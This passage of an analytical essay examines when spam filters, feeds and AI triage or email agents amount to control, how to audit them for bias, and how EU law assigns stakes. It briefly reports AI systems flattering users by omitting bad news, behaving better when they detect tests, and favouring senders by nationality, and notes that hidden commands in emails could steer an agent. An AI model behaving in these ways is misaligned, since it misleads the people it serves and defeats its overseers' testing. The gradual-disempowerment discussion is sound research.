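Five conditions seem relevant to whether a filter's influence amounts to control: the filter reaches many people, they have few alternatives, its effects have a consistent direction, someone can set that direction, and other people are unlikely to notice or reverse it.

Reach affects how much control matters, but control can exist without wide reach. Mr. Gates, the wire editor, chose the news for only about 30,000 families, but he had a great deal of control over what they read about the world in their newspaper. Counting readers can also be misleading, because one of them may run a country and make decisions that affect many other people.

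An alternative source limits control only if it has a different filter, because sources that share a filter tend to hide the same stories. Readers also have to look at the alternative, which they are unlikely to do if nothing seems to be missing.

A consistent direction in filtering decisions is evidence of influence, but influence that nobody directs can be consistent too. Control also doesn't require a consistent direction. A company that could bias its filter has control even before it does so, just as a driver controls a car before turning the wheel.

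Control also requires that the person setting the direction can predict the result. When Li and Gao replaced X's 2023 weights with those from 2026, the order of election posts hardly changed, so access to a setting doesn't guarantee much power over the outcome. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue that certain advanced AI systems are becoming centres of power alongside people, states and companies. Their argument is conceptual and doesn't depend on AI being conscious. An agent that chose a president's reading to advance its own goal would qualify, but an ordinary spam classifier wouldn't, because it has no plans for what its users should believe.

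A filter's influence can continue after people notice it. For example, a government that publishes its list of banned books still controls what bookshops sell. The important measure is therefore the chance that someone both notices the influence and reverses it. If that chance is 10% a month, the influence has a 28% chance of lasting a year, and if it is 1% a month, the influence has an 89% chance of lasting that long.

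Filtering amounts to control mainly when someone can steer it in a predictable direction and the people affected can't easily escape or undo the effect. The stakes depend on how many people it reaches and how important those readers are. Checking whether the filtering leans consistently in one direction helps to show whether anyone has used this power.

### A mail provider and a feed

A large mail provider has more power over senders than over readers. Readers can change provider, although they would have to update their address with every bank and clinic that writes to them. Senders, however, must get through whichever filter the recipient uses. Google showed that it could change how all of Gmail filters mail when it stopped using SURBL's blocklist.

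How likely a filtering decision is to be reversed depends on the sender. Targeted Victory noticed the warnings on WinRed links and complained, and Google dropped the blocklist within about six weeks. A small clinic probably couldn't have done this. A provider that hid all of one party's mail would soon face a similar complaint, but a slight bias could last much longer.

A feed's owner can also set its direction, and readers can leave more easily. But in the X experiment, switching off the ranked feed had no measurable effect on people's opinions, so leaving a feed may not undo its influence. The experiment can't show that anyone at X wanted opinion to shift as it did.

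### One reader whose decisions affect millions

Suppose a prime minister's agent reduces 200 papers a day to 20. One of the 180 it leaves out warns that a planned benefit cut would do serious harm. If missing the warning makes the prime minister one percentage point more likely to approve the cut, and the cut would affect 3 million people, leaving out the paper raises the expected number of people affected by 30,000. That is more than the 20,000 people whose opinions changed in the earlier example of a feed with 10 million users.

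The risk is also distributed differently. The feed changes a small share of many people's opinions, while the missing paper has a 99% chance of changing nothing and a 1% chance of affecting all 3 million.

Leaders have long relied on private secretaries and chiefs of staff, who have biases of their own. If one of them leaves out a paper, a colleague who has read it can still raise it in a meeting. But if every minister uses the same automated agent, it may have filtered out the paper for the colleague too.

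Several people could steer such an agent, including the company that trains it, the aide who writes its instructions and an outsider who hides commands in an email. The agent could also distort the prime minister's view without anyone steering it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI systems often give answers that match a user's stated preferences instead of the facts. An agent with this tendency might omit bad news because the prime minister dislikes it.

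Members of the British parliament have begun to ask who decides the priorities of the AI they use. In a Commons exchange published by Westminster Brief, one member said that Copilot was the only AI members were allowed to use. She asked what progress had been made in getting it to reflect Parliament's priorities instead of Microsoft's, particularly in inbox management.

### How governments sort what the public sends them

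Governments already use AI to sort messages before officials read them. According to FCDO's *Correspondence Triage*, an AI tool is the first to handle every email sent to the British Foreign Office's correspondence mailbox. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in August 2026 that members of the US Congress and their staff use chatbots to sort constituents' mail with little oversight. Congressional Data Coalition's *Civic Revere, a fresh congressional CRM* describes a system whose models tag incoming messages and group them by topic. These tools mostly sort mail for people to deal with. The newsletter Keeping Pace reports that no parliament has formally approved agents that carry out whole tasks alone.

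American agencies also use AI on public comments about proposed rules. Contractors used to photocopy the comments, cut them up and sort the pieces, the law professor Cary Coglianese told Government Executive (2026), so it would be wrong to compare AI with an official who carefully reads every page. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a language model to infer whether each commenter supports a rule. The official inventory entry, HHS's *Using Generative AI for Stance Analysis of Public Comments*, rates this use as affecting neither rights nor safety.

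Sorting matters here because agencies must respond to every significant comment, according to the legal blog Notice & Comment. A single technical objection can be significant even if 10,000 other people wrote about something else. An agency that overlooks it may lose in court, so commenters who discover the mistake have a way to reverse it. But they may not know that the agency used AI. The advocacy group Student Defense asked the US Education Department in July 2025 whether it used AI to analyse comments, got no answer, and sued.

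The British government has published much more about its tool, Consult, which assigns each response in a public consultation to one or more themes. *Consult Evaluation* (2025), by the Incubator for AI, the government unit that built the tool, describes a test in which 125 people checked 87,738 responses to a consultation about disability benefits. In the main phase, the reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 73% of responses. When two reviewers checked the same response, their final themes were identical only 65% of the time.

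The Incubator concluded that Consult was at least as good as a human process, but the reviewers saw Consult's answer before giving their own. If two people each leave 73% of a draft alone and decide independently, both leave the same item alone 53% of the time. They would tend to agree with the draft more than with each other, whether or not the draft was good. The median check took 19 seconds, and people tend to accept a suggestion when correcting it takes effort. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool evaluation* describes a stronger test of a similar tool, a blind comparison with human analysis, and reports that the tool was accurate.

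Omissions were the main problem in the Consult test. Reviewers added 19,047 themes that Consult had missed and removed 6,498 that it had wrongly assigned. These corrections hardly changed the ranking of the most common themes, moving a theme by half a place on average. That is reassuring for a government that wants to know what most people said, but less so about rare arguments, because the ranking test excluded themes found in fewer than 5% of responses. The UK government has said it will use Consult on major consultations without officials reviewing every response, although they can search the responses and check how the tool sorted them.

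### A summary that hid disagreement

Canada's consultation on its AI strategy shows how hard it can be to tell accidental influence from deliberate steering. According to ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), the government received about 64,600 responses from over 11,300 people and used four language models to find common themes. It also used AI to analyse 32 papers from an expert committee.

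Geist (2026), in *An Illusion of Consensus*, compared the government's summary with the experts' papers and found that it had smoothed over their disagreements. For example, some experts wanted quick regulation and others warned that broad rules would hurt Canadian firms, but the summary presented trust in AI as a goal everyone shared. Geist could check this because the government had published the papers. It hadn't published the public's responses, so nobody outside the government could compare them with the summary.

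The language models may have favoured bland points of agreement, in which case nobody directed the influence. Officials may have softened the text afterwards, as they often did before AI. Or ministers may have wanted a summary that supported their plans. BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* notes that the conclusions echoed much of what the prime minister and the AI minister had already advocated, and that it was unclear how the conclusions were reached. The models' first drafts would help to distinguish between these explanations. Geist's comparison also has a weakness, because he too used AI to summarise the papers.

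### How small a tilt an auditor can detect

Suppose a filter blocks about 5% of mail, and an auditor wants to know whether it blocks one group of senders more than another. The number of messages needed from each group is roughly:

*n* ≈ 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*δ*²

Here *p* is the blocking rate and *δ* is the gap the auditor wants to detect. The 16 gives an 80% chance of finding a real gap, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. Because *δ* is squared, a gap one-tenth as large takes 100 times as many messages to find:

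| Gap between the groups | Messages needed per group | Time at 1,000 messages a day per group | Extra messages hidden per billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 304 | Less than a day | 50 million |
| 1 point | 7,600 | 8 days | 10 million |
| 0.1 points | 760,000 | 2 years and 1 month | 1 million |

A filter could hide an extra million of every billion messages from one group, and an outside auditor would need two years to detect it. By then, the provider would probably have changed the filter many times. A provider that handles 100 million messages a day from each group would have enough data to detect the difference after 11 minutes.

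The table also assumes that errors are independent. If each sender supplies 100 messages and the errors on any two messages from the same sender have a correlation of 0.1, the auditor needs about 11 times as many messages. Finding a one-point gap would then take about 83,000 messages per group. Even a confirmed gap wouldn't show who caused it or whether the blocked mail was unwanted.

The Consult test had the same difficulty detecting bias. Reviewers changed the tool's themes for 27.0% of responses from people who reported a disability and 27.6% from people who didn't. The published margins of error are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.4 points higher to 1.6 points lower for people who reported a disability. With rates near 27%, detecting a one-point gap takes about 31,500 responses per group, and the margins imply that the smaller group had only about 9,500.

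A clearer gap appeared among people who preferred not to say whether they were disabled. Reviewers found a point missing from the list of themes in 5.8% of these people's responses, compared with 4.4% of everyone else's. The Incubator considered this difference too small to matter in practice, which is true for a single response. But these people were about a third more likely to raise a missing point, and across 100,000 of their responses the difference would amount to an extra 1,400 with such a point. The test can't show why the two groups differed.

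Sampling works even less well for the prime minister's agent. If the agent leaves out 90% of papers and receives ten a day from each side of a dispute, an auditor would need nearly four years of papers to detect a one-point gap. Testing it with synthetic papers would be much faster, because the auditor could use as many as they liked. A British government team has built a generator of synthetic emails, called Tiger Heron, so that officials can test tools without using real messages (Data in Government's *How we used AI to help government manage its email backlog* (2026)). But Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so an agent might behave better on the synthetic papers.

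### Losing influence without a takeover

A filter can be dangerous even if nobody directs it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose their influence over society even if no person or AI system tried to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well today because people influence them, both openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and through these systems' need for their work and thought. A government that depends on taxes from workers, for example, has a reason to keep them educated and fairly content. If AI did most of the work, the government could live on taxes from AI companies and would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue.

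Losses in one area could then spread to others. Companies that no longer needed workers could use their wealth to influence politicians and public opinion, making it harder for people to vote for a different arrangement. Each AI system might do exactly what its owner asked while society drifted away from what people want. In the extreme case, people could no longer get what they need to live.

Filters are a secondary part of this account. Kulveit and colleagues expect that people will increasingly experience culture through AI systems that select and interpret it, and that politicians will rely on AI for advice. Public consultations might continue but lose their influence. Consult is an example of how this could begin. An official who has to read thousands of responses may find an argument that changes their mind, but is less likely to if they read only a chart of themes.

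The *International AI Safety Report* is more cautious, although two of the researchers behind *Gradual Disempowerment*, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, were in its writing group. Bengio and colleagues define autonomy as the capacity to set goals that reflect one's own values and to act on them. They report evidence that AI can weaken the skills this requires. In one study, doctors were about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of working with it. In an experiment with 2,784 people, they were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Another study found that writing with a chatbot moved people's own opinions towards those the chatbot suggested.

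They also describe benefits, such as clearer explanations of medicine and science and more constructive discussion of divisive subjects. They call it "highly speculative" that individual effects could accumulate until they damage society, and say that researchers lack methods to measure this.

### Why people may keep their influence

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual decline include the feedback that worsens the decline but leave out the feedback that would slow it. People form opinions about a technology, organise against it and change how others use it. A society that slid towards catastrophe without serious opposition would be historically unusual. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist, but they argue that economic pressure would weaken politics and culture at the same time. Jedlička's examples show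 that resistance can change a technology's course, but they don't show that it will succeed in time.

People also choose many of their filters. Someone who mutes political posts is controlling their own feed, and a strict spam filter may give its user what they want. In 18 discussion sessions with 144 members of the public, participants strongly supported Consult and welcomed its human oversight, according to the Incubator's *Insights* page. That support may not extend to a tool that works without human checks.

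Switching sources and using several at once protect people best against influence they can see. A reader who dislikes an angry feed can leave it, and a citizen who sees a biased headline can look elsewhere. A leader has even more protection in one respect, because journalists, opponents and lobbyists want to tell them what their staff left out. These defences weaken if the alternatives rely on the same model, or if the leader's AI agent also screens the journalists and lobbyists.

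### Which steps have happened

The route from a misplaced email to a catastrophe has many steps, and the evidence for them differs greatly:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| A few companies' filters select what billions of people see | Observed |
| One faulty rule hides mail from many unrelated senders | Observed |
| A change in ranking shifts political opinions | Observed in some experiments, not in others |
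| Governments use AI to sort and summarise what the public sends them | Observed |
| People leave AI mistakes uncorrected when checking takes effort | Observed in an experiment |
| AI sorting changes a major government decision | Plausible, but the Canadian case doesn't establish it |
| Someone steers a large filter to gain lasting political power | Possible, but neither the WinRed dispute nor the X experiment shows it |
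| People lose influence over the economy, culture and the state together | Conjecture |
| That loss becomes permanent and catastrophic | Conjecture |

The observed steps don't by themselves make the last two likely. Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on AI replacing most human work and thought, which could happen even if spam filters were perfectly fair.

Kulveit and colleagues propose watching for early signs, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make. A government could similarly record how many public comments an official read in the original, and how often one of those comments changed a policy.

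## Choosing the unit at which stakes are assessed

Two people can agree on every fact about a filter and still disagree about its stakes because they are assessing different units. One may look at a single message, and the other at a rule or model version over the whole time it is in use. An assessor can also look at the whole filter over a year, or at a component, such as a blocklist, across all the systems that rely on it.

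### One filter at four levels

The invented provider from the cost example hides 500,000 of a billion wanted messages a day, and each hidden message costs readers $1.11 on average. Suppose one of its rules, which treats mail from certain servers as suspect, causes 2% of those errors and stays in use for 30 days. The rule relies on a blocklist that four other providers of the same size use all year, with similar results.

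| Unit | Wanted messages hidden | Serious cases | Expected loss | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wanted message | A 1 in 2,000 chance | A 1 in 20 million chance | 0.06 cents | Trivial |
| The server rule, for 30 days | 300,000 | 30 | $333,000 | Moderate, but severe for some senders |
| The whole filter, for a year | 182.5 million | 18,250 | $202 million | High |
| The blocklist at all five providers, for a year | 18.25 million | 1,825 | $20 million | High, especially for listed senders |

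A wider unit doesn't always have a larger total. The blocklist affects five providers but causes only a small share of the errors at each, so its total is a tenth of the whole filter's. It still needs a separate assessment because a sender on the list may be unable to reach readers at any of the five.

The yearly figure can also make a bad rule look minor, as it could with Microsoft's link rule. The server rule causes less than 0.2% of the filter's errors that year, even if it shuts some small businesses out of every inbox for a month.

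The most useful unit usually matches a decision somebody has to make. A reader deciding whether to search the spam folder cares about one message. An engineer about to release a rule needs to know its effect over the time it is likely to run, and the owner who sets the budget for checking the filter needs the yearly total. The people who maintain the blocklist need to know its effect at every provider, which no single provider can tell them.

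An owner could make a filter look harmless by choosing small units. If the provider split the server rule into 100 rules that each hid 100 wanted messages a day, it could describe each one as minor. The assessor can avoid this by grouping decisions that share a cause, whatever the owner calls them. A group may include systems from different companies. Kim and colleagues found that language models from different developers often choose the same wrong answer, so two email agents with different names may need to be assessed together.

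### What a larger total changes

Adding up decisions doesn't by itself change which option is best. If showing a certain kind of message causes one cent of expected harm and hiding it causes two, the filter should show it, whether there is one such message or a billion.

The total does change how much effort the decision deserves. An audit that cost $1 million and reduced the whole filter's losses by 1% would save about $2 million a year, so it would be worth doing. The same audit would be a waste for the server rule alone, because that rule's entire losses are only a third of the audit's cost.

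Assessing the total can also change which option is best when the combined harm differs from the sum of the separate harms, as with the shop that loses every order for a week. Shifting 20,000 votes may decide some elections but not others. Even a careful assessor who considered each order or vote separately would miss this.

### Christiano's low-stakes setting

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want), defines low stakes in terms of groups of decisions. In *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), he calls a situation low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions". In such a situation, people care about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. The system may behave badly for a while when its inputs change, but people can correct it before anything irreversible happens.

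The formal version uses three quantities. Let *d* be the largest difference that any one decision can make, and *T* the total number of decisions. Let *L* be the delay before the system can learn from new data, measured in decisions. The goal is that the system's total loss, compared with a system that always tries to do what people want, should be at most roughly:

*d* · *L* · √*T*

"Roughly" here means up to some constant multiplier. If the multiplier is 1, *d* is $1 and *L* is 1,000 decisions, the limit works out as follows:

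| Decisions | Limit on the total loss | Limit per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $1 million | $1 |
| 100 million | $10 million | 10 cents |
| 10 billion | $100 million | 1 cent |

The average loss shrinks as the system learns, but the total keeps growing. A setting can therefore be low-stakes in Christiano's sense and still involve a great deal of money. His definition requires only that the damage a system could do before retraining, *d* × *L*, be small compared with everything at stake.

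Because *L* counts decisions, the same delay matters more at a larger provider. If a fault takes a day to correct, *L* is a billion at the invented provider and a million at a provider a thousandth its size. If no message is worth more than $1, the fault could cost at most $1 billion at the large provider and $1 million at the small one. Correcting it within ten minutes would reduce the large provider's maximum loss to about $7 million. Real faults rarely hide every message, so actual losses would be much lower.

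Mathematicians can prove a limit of this kind for some simple models. Christiano argues that neural networks should behave similarly, but does not prove it. He also assumes that training gives each decision its correct value, and he considers finding a good enough measure of value the main difficulty.

### When mail filtering fails the definition

Newsletters and advertisements mostly fit the definition. Losing one does little harm, the reader can often recover it from the spam folder, and the filter can learn from the correction.

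A single important message violates the first condition, because *d* depends on the worst case rather than the average. The court order in the Florida case concerned fees of up to $1 million, so the lawyers' mail was not low-stakes, even if nearly every other message in it was worth a fraction of a cent.

Correction can also come too late. Microsoft took more than a week to finish repairing its faulty link rule, and by then some of the hidden messages were useless. A company can correct a feed's ranking in an afternoon, but the X experiment suggests that this may not undo the effect on people's opinions.

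People rarely complain about mail they don't know they have missed. Suppose a filter hides 1,000 wanted messages and shows 1,000 junk ones. Readers report 50 of the junk messages (5%) but find and rescue only ten of the hidden ones (1%), so junk looks like a problem five times as large, although the two errors are equally common. If the provider retrains the filter on these figures without correcting for this difference, the filter will become stricter and hide more wanted mail, and collecting more data in the same way won't help.

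One commenter on Christiano's post later argued that existing techniques had mostly solved the low-stakes version of the alignment problem. That may be right where people can judge the results, but even a better training method can't learn from complaints that nobody made.

Christiano warns that even in low-stakes settings, if people can't understand what AI systems are doing, the world could get worse "in a thousand tiny pieces" without any sudden disaster. A spam filter is much simpler. An engineer could understand each of its mistakes, but only if somebody looked for them.

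### Treating choices as policies

*Claude's Constitution* (January 2026 edition) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants its AI model, Claude, to have. It calls Claude's decisions about how to respond "more like policies than individual choices", because many people with different needs send Claude similar messages. Anthropic wants Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the best response to the whole group.

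The document gives the example of 1,000 people asking which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when combined. Most are probably curious or worried about safety, and the information is easy to find, so Claude can answer. Other requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would use the answer to harm others.

An email agent could use the same exercise to decide whether to include notices from no-reply addresses. Suppose that out of 1,000 notices, 990 are routine and ten change an appointment. If each notice takes one cent's worth of the reader's time and each missed change costs $50, including them all costs $10 and leaving them all out costs $500.

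The calculation for a single notice gives the same answer, since a 1% chance of losing $50 is an expected loss of 50 cents, far more than the one cent it costs to read the notice. Imagining 1,000 notices helps because a 1% chance is easier to ignore than ten patients missing their appointments. If the briefing has room for only five items, the agent must also consider the value of whatever each notice would displace.

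Anthropic gives two other reasons for considering the combined effect. Claude talks to so many people at once that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Its errors can also repeat across conversations, which may make them harder to correct. An email agent that slightly favoured one kind of sender would raise both concerns.

The constitution sets out what Anthropic wants and doesn't measure what Claude does. It lists fair and equal treatment among the values Claude should weigh, but in the experiment with email requests to a professor, Claude chose between two people by nationality in nearly all of its answers.

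### Scoring agents one action at a time

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) also measured risk at the smallest unit, the tool call. This is a single command from an agent, such as a request to fetch a file or send a message. The study used a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from customers' use of Claude. Claude rated the risk of each call from 1 (a mistake would have no bad consequences) to 10 (a mistake could do substantial harm), and also rated how independently the agent was working.

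Agents that monitored email and alerted staff to urgent business messages had an average risk score of 1.7, despite a high autonomy score of 7.5. Retrieving and displaying patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk. Only 0.8% of all actions appeared irreversible (sending an email to a customer, for example), and 73% appeared to have some human involvement.

These results are reassuring about individual actions, but even a low rate of irreversible actions can matter over a day's work. If each action independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, an agent that took 100 actions a day would have a 55% chance of taking at least one irreversible action that day. Most such actions would be harmless, like sending an ordinary email. Real agents also differ widely, and nearly half of the sample came from software engineering.

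Anthropic acknowledges that the method examines each action in isolation and can't show how actions combine into longer sequences. The method also gives no score when an email agent leaves a message out of a briefing, because the omission isn't a tool call.

The scores are also Claude's own estimates. Anthropic checked its methods against internal data where it could, but privacy rules prevented it from inspecting customers' data directly. It suspects that many of the riskiest-looking actions came from tests.

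### Rare patterns across many conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) shows how different the same rate can look at another scale. The researchers used Claude to classify 1.5 million ordinary conversations that people had with Claude in one week of December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, or in which people left moral judgements or important personal decisions to the AI.

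The most common severe problem was the potential to distort beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion or making up information. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with this problem.

The rate also depends on which conversations the researchers group together. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Software made up around 40% of all conversations, so the overall average is a poor guide for someone asking for marriage advice.

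In 0.048% of conversations, the researchers found signs that someone had actually adopted a distorted belief, rather than just a potential for harm. They think this is probably an underestimate, since people who later regret following bad advice may never mention it to the chatbot. But some cases may be less serious than their ratings. When the researchers checked the ratings against people's, over 95% were within one level on a four-level scale, so a person might have called some of the "severe" conversations moderate. With a rate below one in 1,000, a few such differences could noticeably change the total.

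Sharma and colleagues also found that, among conversations users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This is a more serious difficulty for Christiano's approach than missing complaints, because a company that trained its model on these ratings could make the problem worse. However, people who choose to rate a conversation may differ from those who don't, and some may truly want the AI to decide for them.

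### What European law counts

European laws use different units, so the same filter can be subject to one law and not another. The table compares three legal tests using three examples:

| Legal test | Unit | A newsletter in the spam folder | Software that rejects job applicants without human review | A social media feed with 100 million EU users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | One decision about a person | Almost certainly not covered | Covered | Rarely covered |
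| The AI Act's list of high-risk uses | A system's intended use | Not covered | Covered | Ordinary ranking not covered |
| The Digital Services Act's systemic-risk assessment | A whole platform, every year | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) gives a spam filter as an example of fully automatic decision-making, but hiding one gardening newsletter hardly affects the recipient significantly. Hiding one newsletter from each of a million people doesn't meet the test either, because the test applies to each person separately.

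Zuiderveen Borgesius warns that "many small decisions, taken together, can have large effects". His example is AI-driven pricing that leads some groups to consistently pay more. Each overcharge might be too small to count as significant, even if the yearly cost to the group was large.

Courts can interpret a "decision" broadly. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to software that ranks job applications for a manager who rarely looks beyond the top ten.

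The AI Act has four levels of risk and puts its strictest requirements, short of a ban, on high-risk uses in areas such as employment, education and essential public services. These uses include filtering job applications and prioritizing emergency calls. The same classifier could therefore be low-risk when sorting newsletters and high-risk when sorting job applicants. The Act makes exceptions for some narrow procedural tasks, and its preamble gives sorting incoming documents into categories as an example. Some triage tools might qualify, but not if they profile people.

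Testing the software alone may not be enough. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment*, describe the "framing trap", the mistake of assuming that a whole system is fair because one component passed a test. They assessed a recruitment tool at a large public organisation by mapping what information went into each decision and who used the result, including the steps people carried out. The paper evaluates their own method, so it can't establish that the method finds more problems than a simpler assessment would.

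The AI Act also has a test for a shared component, the general-purpose AI model. It presumes that such a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the developer must then assess and reduce that risk. The test could cover a model that runs inside many companies' email agents, even if each agent seems harmless. But training computation is only a rough guide to a model's influence, since it doesn't measure how many people rely on the model or what they use it for.

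The Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring an assessment of a filter's total effect. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess systemic risks, including risks to public debate, elections and users' wellbeing. According to the law firm Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead*, they must do this every year and then act to reduce the risks. The threshold depends on how many users a platform has, regardless of who they are, so an email agent used only by the EU's 27 heads of government would fall far below it.

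The law's definition of a platform also excludes email. A provider could filter mail for 100 million Europeans, and this law would not require it to assess the combined effect. Neither the GDPR's test nor the AI Act's list of uses would normally require that assessment either.

The European Commission has begun to apply the systemic-risk rules to feed design. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok had broken the law with features such as infinite scrolling, which the Commission said could put users into "autopilot mode". Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that a fine could reach 6% of the global turnover of TikTok's parent company, ByteDance. That would be about $11 billion, based on the $186 billion ByteDance reportedly hoped to take in 2025. TikTok called the findings false and promised to challenge them.

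In July, the Commission reached a similar preliminary conclusion about Instagram and Facebook, according to NL Times' *"Addictive design"* (2026). MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) lists personalised recommendation algorithms, autoplay and notifications among the features at issue. In November, the EU told TikTok to change its For You feed because of a "rabbit hole effect", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

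The first fine under the Digital Services Act was for breaking transparency rules, which was easier to prove than how X's ranking had affected the population. X's breaches included misleading blue checkmarks and an inadequate public record of its advertisements, according to Pingen (2026) in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*. The Commission has since extended a separate investigation into X's recommendation systems, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*. That investigation also covers whether X assessed the risks of its AI tool Grok before adding features that significantly changed the platform, so the Commission is looking at individual changes as well as the whole service.

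### If everything looks high-stakes once summed

The main objection to assessing totals is that almost anything looks important if enough people use it. Suppose a website with 3 billion daily readers switches to a font that adds a tenth of a second to each person's daily reading time. At $18 an hour, the lost time is worth about $1.5 million a day, or $548 million a year. That is more than twice the loss from the invented spam filter, but few people would want a public inquiry into the font change.

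An assessor can distinguish the two cases by leaving out all the trivial losses. The font's total falls to zero, because nobody loses more than about 37 seconds a year. The filter's total falls only from $202 million to about $183 million, because most of it comes from people who each lose $10,000. The assessor can therefore treat the filter as high-stakes without deciding whether billions of tiny delays add up to a serious harm.

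A realistic comparison for the total is a slightly less strict filter, since few providers would consider having no filter at all. Suppose the less strict filter would hide 100,000 fewer wanted messages a day, saving readers about $111,000, and let through 5 million more junk messages, costing them about $55,000. The decision about the cutoff is then worth about $20 million a year to readers, a tenth of the current filter's total losses.

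The benefits have to cover the same people and period as the losses. Comparing a year of lost messages with the benefit of blocking one fraud would be misleading, as would comparing the harm to one reader with the time saved by everyone. Similarly, Sharma and colleagues' estimate of 76,000 conversations a day shows that a rare problem could affect many people, but it includes no comparison between the chatbot and the friends, websites or fortune-tellers those people might have consulted instead.

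In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks Claude to make comparisons of this kind. Claude should consider, among other things, how likely and how reversible a harm is, how many people it would affect, and whether it would have happened anyway. Claude must also weigh the benefits, and should never assume that refusing is automatically safe. The constitution doesn't assign numbers to these considerations, so two careful assessors could reach different verdicts.

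Even a complete comparison may not show who loses. Suppose the invented provider has 50 million users, and the less strict filter would save them $20 million a year overall but double the losses of the 1 million who get most of their mail in a less common language. Each of those users would lose about $4 more a year, while each of the other 49 million would gain about 50 cents. The change would lower total losses but might be unfair to the smaller group, so the assessor should report that group's losses separately.

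## Choosing safeguards and routes of appeal

An owner who knows roughly how much harm a filter's errors do can decide which precautions are worth taking. Some precautions catch mistakes before anybody complains. Readers and senders need a way to challenge the mistakes that remain.

### Keeping hidden messages recoverable

The simplest precaution is to hold suspect messages for a while instead of deleting or refusing them. Microsoft could release the mail that its faulty link rule had quarantined in February 2026, but not the mail that Outlook.com refused in November. Holding mail makes almost any false positive reversible if someone notices in time, but Gmail deletes spam after 30 days and a login code may expire in ten minutes. It also takes up storage and leaves dangerous messages where recipients can open them.

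Readers are more likely to look if the provider sends them a list of what it has hidden. A list lets recipients catch errors that only they can recognise, but it takes time to read. If a daily list takes ten seconds and a reader's time is worth $18 an hour, the list costs the reader $5 every hundred days. In the earlier cost example, someone who gets 20 wanted messages a day loses one in that time, at an average cost of $1.11, so the list isn't worth reading. It would be worth reading for a lawyer if one in every 1,000 hidden messages cost $10,000, because the average loss would then be at least $10.

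A provider could shorten the list by including only messages from people the reader has written to before, or those that barely crossed the cutoff. The list still fails if readers stop opening it or can't tell from a subject line that a message matters. For an email agent, the surrounding program should compile the list, because a model that overlooked a message might also leave it off the list.

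Logging the reason for each decision helps engineers find errors with a shared cause. If one rule has hidden 300,000 wanted messages, counting complaints by rule will reveal the problem much sooner than reading them one by one. Reasons also help senders. For example, Gmail returns code 4.7.30 when it slows a bulk sender's mail because DKIM failed, and 4.7.31 when the domain lacks a usable DMARC record. However, logs reduce privacy because they record who writes to whom.

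A logged reason can also be true but incomplete. The gardening newsletter had a 94% spam score because of its subject line, its shortened link and its server. Removing any one of these would have brought the score below the 90% cutoff, so a log that listed only the server would be misleading. A clinic can't work out what to change from a vague reason such as "low reputation".

### Checking a random sample

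Checking hidden messages at random catches errors that nobody reports. Suppose an auditor checks 3,000 of them and finds that all are junk. If a share *p* of all hidden messages were wanted, the chance of finding none in the sample would be:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰

This chance is 5% when *p* is about 0.001. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.1% of the hidden messages were wanted. If the true share were higher, a sample with no errors would occur less than 5% of the time. A useful shortcut is to divide three by the number of messages checked:

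| Messages checked, with no errors found | Upper limit on the share that were wanted | Wanted messages a day at that limit, if the filter hides a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 million |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100,000 |

Finding no wanted messages in a sample of 3,000 hidden ones would reassure a small firm, but a large provider with the same result could still be hiding a million wanted messages a day. The invented provider in the cost example hides 500,000 wanted messages and a billion junk ones, so about 0.05% of its hidden mail is wanted. A sample of 3,000 hidden messages would have a 22% chance of containing no wanted ones.

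The result is also easy to confuse with the share of wanted mail that the filter hides. If the same provider blocked 10 billion junk messages a day instead of one billion, wanted mail would fall to 0.005% of the hidden messages. The sample would look ten times better, although readers would lose just as many wanted messages.

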